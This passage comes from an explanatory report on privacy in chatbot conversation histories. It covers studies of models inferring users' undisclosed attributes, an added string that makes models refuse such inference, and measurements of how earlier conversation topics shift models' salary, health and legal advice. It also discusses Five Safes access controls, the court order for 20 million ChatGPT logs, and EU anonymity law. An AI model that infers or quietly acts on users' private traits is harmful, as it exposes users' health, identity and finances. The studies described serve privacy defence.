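An intruder who gets a refusal can still guess, so the success rates of zero understate the risk. When Yan and colleagues assumed a random guess after each refusal, the success rate for Llama 3.1 rose from 0 to 13 per cent. An intruder who always guessed the most common value would probably do better.

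This also weakens one of their arguments for refusal. They say that rewriting can't fully protect attributes with few possible values, because the model can always guess. Rewriting cut Llama 2 13B's accuracy on gender from 79 to 53 per cent, while the added string cut it to zero. But a coin toss gets gender right about half the time, so 53 per cent is already close to what the intruder could achieve without the text.

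The string's main weakness is that its effect depends on the model. A string built for three Llama models also worked on two newer ones that the software had not used, cutting accuracy from 33 to 7 per cent on one and from 54 to 0 per cent on the other. This is useful evidence that the string transfers between models, but all five come from the same family. The researchers report no results for the added string on GPT-4o or Gemini. An intruder can also delete the string, since it isn't part of the message.

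### What a model uses without saying it

Even a perfect refusal controls only what a model says about a person, not how the model uses what the person wrote. A chatbot could decline to guess a user's income and still recommend cheaper hotels because of earlier messages about debt.

Neplenbroek and colleagues tested how much earlier conversation changes a model's advice. They took the 8,011 conversations and another 26,521 from people in India and the United States, all of whom had described themselves in surveys. They ended each conversation with questions about what salary to ask for, whether to see a doctor, eligibility for benefits, the law and politics. Three open-weight models answered 50 questions on each subject. The questions were the same for everyone, so any difference in the answers came from the conversation before them.

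The recommended salary differed by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations, but by far less between demographic groups. Where the group differences were statistically significant, the gap between the two most distant groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. On the other subjects, at most 2.5 answers in 50 differed between groups.

The topic of the conversation usually predicted the advice better than the user's demographics did. People who had asked about luxury travel got higher salary recommendations, while those who had mentioned a tight budget or a job search got lower ones. Some effects had no obvious logic. The models were more likely to advise users who had been discussing pets to see a doctor. After a conversation about abortion, Gemma's legal advice was more favourable to the user and Qwen's was less favourable.

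The next table compares pairs of users and shows the average difference between the salaries that Gemma recommended to them.

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same demographic group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different demographic groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Two people from the same group who discussed the same topic got salaries almost $1,500 apart. A different topic adds about $180 to that gap, and a different group adds at most $14. Broad topics therefore explain only a small part of the variation in these conversations. Topic explained much more in the other collection, where the researchers used 560 narrower topics.

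Topics can still stand in for demographics, because different groups discuss different things. Younger people talked about job searches more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower salary recommendations. Women and non-binary people more often discussed gender and LGBTQ+ identity, and the models gave more liberal answers after such conversations. But the evidence that topics account for the group differences is modest, since the influence of demographics fell by only about 14 per cent when Neplenbroek and colleagues added topics to their statistical model.

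The models probably did not infer users' attributes and then adjust their advice. When the researchers asked Kimi to infer seven attributes, it did better than always guessing the most common answer only for gender and English proficiency. These results are much weaker than those from complete ChatGPT histories, perhaps because each test used a single conversation, often on a subject the researchers had suggested. A model with years of messages might infer more about a user and adjust its advice more.

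The set-up also limits how well the dollar figures apply to real users. The models had to answer with a single number or with yes or no, and the added questions were unrelated to the conversations before them. Someone who asks a chatbot about a salary would normally have been discussing their own job.

Neplenbroek and colleagues also told the models not to base their advice on any characteristic of the user. This reduced the differences only for political questions. One possible reason is that the instruction doesn't cover a past request for budget hotels, which isn't a characteristic of the user. A chatbot could therefore refuse every question about its users' ages and still recommend lower salaries to young people who had asked it for help finding work.

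## Controlling access and use

A chatbot that refuses to guess a user's age can still act on clues about it, so providers also need rules for how they may use conversations. Statistical offices have had similar rules for decades. When they can't make a file safe without making it useless, they keep the detail and control who uses the file, for what purpose and where.

### The Five Safes

In the early 2000s, staff at the UK's Office for National Statistics devised a checklist for these decisions that is now known as the Five Safes. An office considers the five parts together, so strict controls on one can make up for weakness in another. For example, a very detailed file may be acceptable in a locked room, but a file that anyone can download has to be safe by itself.

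| Part | What the office decides | For conversation histories |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Whether this is a proper use of the data | A study of how people ask about medicines might qualify, but a list of likely patients would not |
| People | Whether these researchers will follow the rules | The same training and penalties could apply |
| Settings | Whether the place of access prevents misuse | The office must also control which AI models researchers can run |
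| Data | How much the data could reveal by themselves | A great deal, even after redaction |
| Outputs | Whether the results could reveal anything about a person | Staff can check counts, but quotations are harder |

The strictest setting is a secure research room, or a remote connection that works like one. Researchers analyse the data on the office's computers, which have no internet access and don't let them copy anything out. Staff check each table before releasing it. A common rule of thumb requires at least ten people behind every figure, and staff also look for pairs of tables that a reader could subtract from each other.

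A room like this would stop most of the linkage attacks described earlier, because the agents had to search the web for a matching person. But some of the models Wen and Li tested could name people without searching.

The secure room does even less to prevent attribute disclosure, because a model can infer an illness from a conversation without an outside source. Researchers also need a model, since nobody can read a million conversations. The office could log every prompt or allow only prompts it has approved in advance, such as an instruction to sort conversations by topic.

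Zaman and Garimella recommend controlled access of this kind for chat logs, contracts that forbid researchers from identifying or profiling anyone, and repeated audits of what a model can still infer. The contracts would need an exception for the audits, since the rule would otherwise have prohibited Zaman and Garimella's own study.

Output checks work as well for counts of conversations as for counts of people. But researchers who study conversation often want to quote it, and a checker can't calculate how many people could have written the sentence about dialysis and refereeing. A safer rule would allow only invented examples. A model trained on the histories is also an output, and no checker can read it to see what it has memorised.

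Under Anthropic's arrangement, outside researchers see only group descriptions and percentages, so their access is more restricted than in a research room. This protects users better, but the researchers can't check the model's descriptions against the conversations.

### Data that serve only statistics

The United Nations' Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics also limit statistical offices to using the individual data they collect only for statistics. In the United States, when an agency has collected data under a promise to use them only for statistics, the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act forbids any other use without the respondent's informed consent. For example, the agency can't use someone's survey answers to cut their benefits or investigate them without that consent.

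Similar protection for the census can even keep data out of court. After the 1980 census, local governments in Colorado and New Jersey argued that the Census Bureau had undercounted their residents and sought its address lists as evidence. In *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that the Bureau did not have to hand them over.

This rule has no ready counterpart for conversation. A statistical office never has to use the fact that Anna Berg has diabetes to help her, but a chatbot has to use her question about metformin to answer it. Under a strict statistical-use rule, the provider could count how many users ask about the drug but could not tell any of them whether to take it.

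A weaker rule would let the provider use a message only for the purpose for which the user sent it. European data protection law already has a similar principle, called purpose limitation. But *Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, an expert report for the Council of Europe, describes this principle as difficult to enforce for language models, partly because it is often unclear whether training data include personal data and how developers use that personal data (Barberá and Popa-Fabre, 2025). The report also warns that a model may generate sensitive information without the responsible organisation knowing.

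More specific rules are easier to check. One such rule would separate a chatbot's memory from advertising, so that notes made to improve its replies could not influence which adverts a user sees. The rule has to cover the conversation as well as the notes, because advertising software that can read a question about metformin can infer diabetes again. Advertisers can also learn about users without seeing the text. If the provider shows an advert only to people it believes have diabetes, anyone who clicks on it reveals to the advertiser that they probably have diabetes.

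A provider could also ban profiling by health, religion or politics. An auditor can look for these attributes in stored notes and advertising categories, but that check would miss the effect that past topics can have on a model's advice.

Retention limits reduce what a later intruder can find, especially facts a user mentioned only once. The limits must cover the chatbot's notes as well as the messages.

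### What users want done with inferences

Users also distinguish between these purposes. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that reads someone's exported ChatGPT history, infers things the person has not stated and shows which messages led to each inference. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users in the United States tried it on their own histories and rated 215 inferences in total. Almost all rated 12 each, six that they picked and six that the tool flagged as especially sensitive.

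The table shows their average comfort with three uses, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Use of the inference | All inferences | About relationships | About interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform improves later conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers choose adverts | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Outside tools act for the user | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

Participants reasoned that they had chosen to deal with the platform and got something in return, but had made no such bargain with anyone else. This supports separating memory from advertising. However, each question paired one recipient with one purpose, so the figures can't show whether people objected to advertisers having the inference or to its use for adverts. About half the participants found the idea of tools acting on their behalf too abstract to distinguish from advertising.

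People were fairly comfortable with the inferences themselves, with an average comfort of 4.0, although 14 of the 18 people were uncomfortable with at least one. They were much less comfortable with the 23 intrusive inferences that surprised them, which scored 1.74, than with the 12 intrusive ones they expected, which scored 3.17.

Participants rated 22 inferences as both inaccurate and uncomfortable, and 15 as accurate and uncomfortable. A provider that guarded only against correct guesses would miss more than half of the uncomfortable inferences. In one case, the tool inferred an interest in acting from a brainstorming session the participant had done for a course.

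People wanted to correct inferences that were wrong and to stop accurate but private ones from reaching anyone else. Some wanted inferences from a temporary task to expire, and some wanted the platform to ask before sharing anything. Monteiro and colleagues warn that approving every action by an outside tool could become too much work for users.

The eighteen participants were familiar with AI and willing to run their whole chat history through a research tool, so they are probably more relaxed about privacy than most people. Someone hiding an illness from an employer, or a pregnancy from a partner, has good reason not to volunteer. The inferences came from the researchers' tool, so they don't show what OpenAI infers about its users.

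### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

A court can override a provider's rules on retention and access. The New York Times, other publishers and a group of authors are suing OpenAI for training its models on their work. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025). According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), that duty ended on 26 September 2025, although the Times still wanted the company to keep some data from the preceding months.

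The publishers also wanted to search conversations for copies of their articles. They first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then settled for 20 million. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes the 20 million as a random sample of consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, with none from business or education accounts.

In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. She considered all the conversations relevant, even those without copied text, because OpenAI's defence rests partly on how people use ChatGPT. She accepted that users' privacy concerns were sincere but relied on three protections: the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, the company was removing identifying details, and a protective order would restrict what the other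 side could do with the text.

In its objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that removing names, contact details and identifying numbers does not make a conversation private. Its process for removing them was not designed to remove medical details, finances or trading strategies that don't directly identify anyone. In disclosure control terms, the judge had relied on a protection against identity disclosure, and OpenAI replied that this protection did not prevent attribute disclosure. OpenAI had a stake in the lawsuit, but the evidence from redaction tools supports its point.

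OpenAI had proposed an alternative that resembles official practice. The parties would search the sample for agreed terms and for strings of words from the plaintiffs' works, and OpenAI would hand over only the matches. Software would sort the remaining conversations into categories, and the parties would receive the results without the text. The publishers had estimated that between 0.001 and 0.006 per cent of conversations were relevant to their works, which is 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. They raised a concern about exposing their lawyers' preparatory work, but OpenAI dismissed the concern as vague.

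Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he found them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". That is the standard for reviewing a magistrate judge's order of this kind, so the ruling doesn't establish that the logs are anonymous or that full production was the best way to get the evidence.

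OpenAI has since complied. Its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes some of the controls, which the table sorts under the Five Safes.

| Part | Arrangement for the 20 million conversations |
|---|---|
| Projects | The copyright litigation |
| People | The publishers' and authors' outside lawyers and technical consultants |
| Settings | Controls to prevent copying and printing of text not directly relevant to the case |
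| Data | Identifying details removed, but much private information probably left in |
| Outputs | A duty not to make the data public outside the court process |

This is much closer to a secure research room than to a public release. The data is its weakest part. OpenAI now says the process is meant to remove "PII and other private information" (PII means personally identifiable information), which sounds broader than what it described in its objection. The difference may be small, since passwords are the only example of other private information in its November 2025 post. Users also had no chance to refuse, unlike someone who receives a voluntary survey.

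In a brief filed in October 2026, OpenAI reported that its expert had found 24 word-for-word reproductions in the sample, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one conversation in 830,000. The publishers needed the rest of the sample to establish how rare such copying is, but an independent expert could have calculated the rate in a secure room and given both sides only the matches and the total.

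In March, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, dating from before the company added a filter to block copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs. Both sides have asked Judge Stein to decide the main issue, whether the training was lawful, without a trial. He had not yet ruled in November, when he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

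### When the law treats data as anonymous

European data protection law doesn't cover anonymous data, so it applies to conversation logs only if they aren't anonymous. In 2014, a group of EU regulators called the Article 29 Working Party published an opinion with three tests for anonymity. Data might not be anonymous if someone can single out a person's record, link two records about the same person, or infer information about a person. The regulators defined inference as deducing an attribute with significant probability from other attributes.

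Conversation histories do badly on all three tests. Almost every long history is unique, and models can link some of them to public profiles and infer attributes the writer never stated. The inference test is also very broad because it has no baseline. Read strictly, it would count a guess that someone in Montana is white, even if the guess relied only on the state's demographics.

The opinion is only guidance. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identifiable person. Under its Recital 26, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the organisation or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, the time and the available technology. This test resembles the German standard of de facto anonymity, and cheap AI agents weaken both in the same way. But it covers only identification, so if nobody is reasonably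 likely to identify the writer, it doesn't matter how much the text reveals about them.

In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU Court of Justice held that data with codes in place of names are not necessarily personal for every recipient. It depends on whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people. An EU agency, the Single Resolution Board, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed bank and sent some, coded in this way, to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the agency could match the codes to people. Because it could identify them, it still had to tell them who would receive their comments.

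The same de-identified chat log can therefore be personal data for the provider and anonymous for a research team. Data protection law would then not apply if the team inferred the writers' illnesses, though a contract could forbid it. A team whose agent can search the web would find it harder to claim that it can't identify anyone. The UK regulator's guidance of March 2025, with its motivated intruder test, also focuses on whether people can be identified.

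European law also covers inferences about identifiable people. Case C-184/20 (2022) concerned a Lithuanian law that required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare his interests. An ethics commission published such declarations online, and they could include the name of a spouse or partner. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that publishing the name counted as processing sensitive data because readers could infer someone's sexual orientation from it, even if the declaration didn't state it.

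The Court took a similar view of health in case C-21/23 (2024), about a pharmacy that sold medicines through Amazon. It held that customers' orders were health data even if the medicines might be for someone else. The question about metformin is very similar, so a provider that can identify the user who asks it probably holds health data, and would need explicit consent or another exception that GDPR allows for sensitive data.

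| Test or ruling | What it concerns | Covers inferences? |
|---|---|---|
| EU regulators' opinion, 2014 | Singling out, linking and inferring | **Yes** |
| GDPR Recital 26 | Whether anyone is reasonably likely to identify the person | No |
| *EDPS v SRB*, 2025 | Whether a particular recipient can identify the person | No |
| UK guidance, 2025 | Whether a motivated intruder could identify the person | Not on its own |
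| C-184/20, 2022 | Whether data about an identifiable person indirectly reveal something sensitive | **Yes** |

Given the two rulings on sensitive data, GDPR offers some protection against inferences by a provider that knows who its users are. Zaman and Garimella, citing the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, write that laws like GDPR offer "virtually no protection against inferred data", which is too strong for such a provider but closer to the truth for logs that pass as anonymous. American law can have the same gap. Pilgram and colleagues note that California's consumer privacy law excludes data that nobody could reasonably link to an individual. GDPR also exempts purely personal or household activities, so it may not cover the husband who pastes his wife's messages into a chatbot.

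In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a version of the recipient-based approach to GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for an organisation that is not reasonably likely to be able to identify the person, even if a later recipient could. This change would make it easier to treat de-identified logs as anonymous and would increase reliance on contracts. It can take effect only if the European Parliament and the member states agree, and the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers in February 2026 to reject it. The authorities also plan new guidelines on anonymisation. Whether these keep the 2014 inference test matters more for conversation than for most other data.

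### Risk that changes after release

All of these tests produce a result for a particular moment. In *Data Privacy in the AI Era and Implications for Survey Practice* (July 2026), Lin and Slavković argue that this is no longer enough, even for official surveys. Statistical offices have usually assessed each release separately, using assumptions about what an intruder might know. But people now reuse published data, link them to other sources and feed them into models, so Lin and Slavković describe privacy risk as "temporal, adaptive, and cumulative".

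An office might publish unprotected figures for a state and later publish protected figures for its counties. The second release may meet its formal privacy guarantee but still reveal more when someone combines it with the first. Differential privacy can add up the privacy loss from several protected releases, but it can't limit what people learn from unprotected ones.

Lin and Slavković don't set out a procedure for tracking the risk, but a custodian of conversation histories could repeat its test attacks whenever a much stronger model appears, and keep a list of related data that have become public since the last test. It could then remove more detail or close access if the risk had become too high. This works only while the custodian controls every copy, as OpenAI could with logs that lawyers read on a system it controls. No provider can do this for a public dataset that thousands of people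 have already downloaded.
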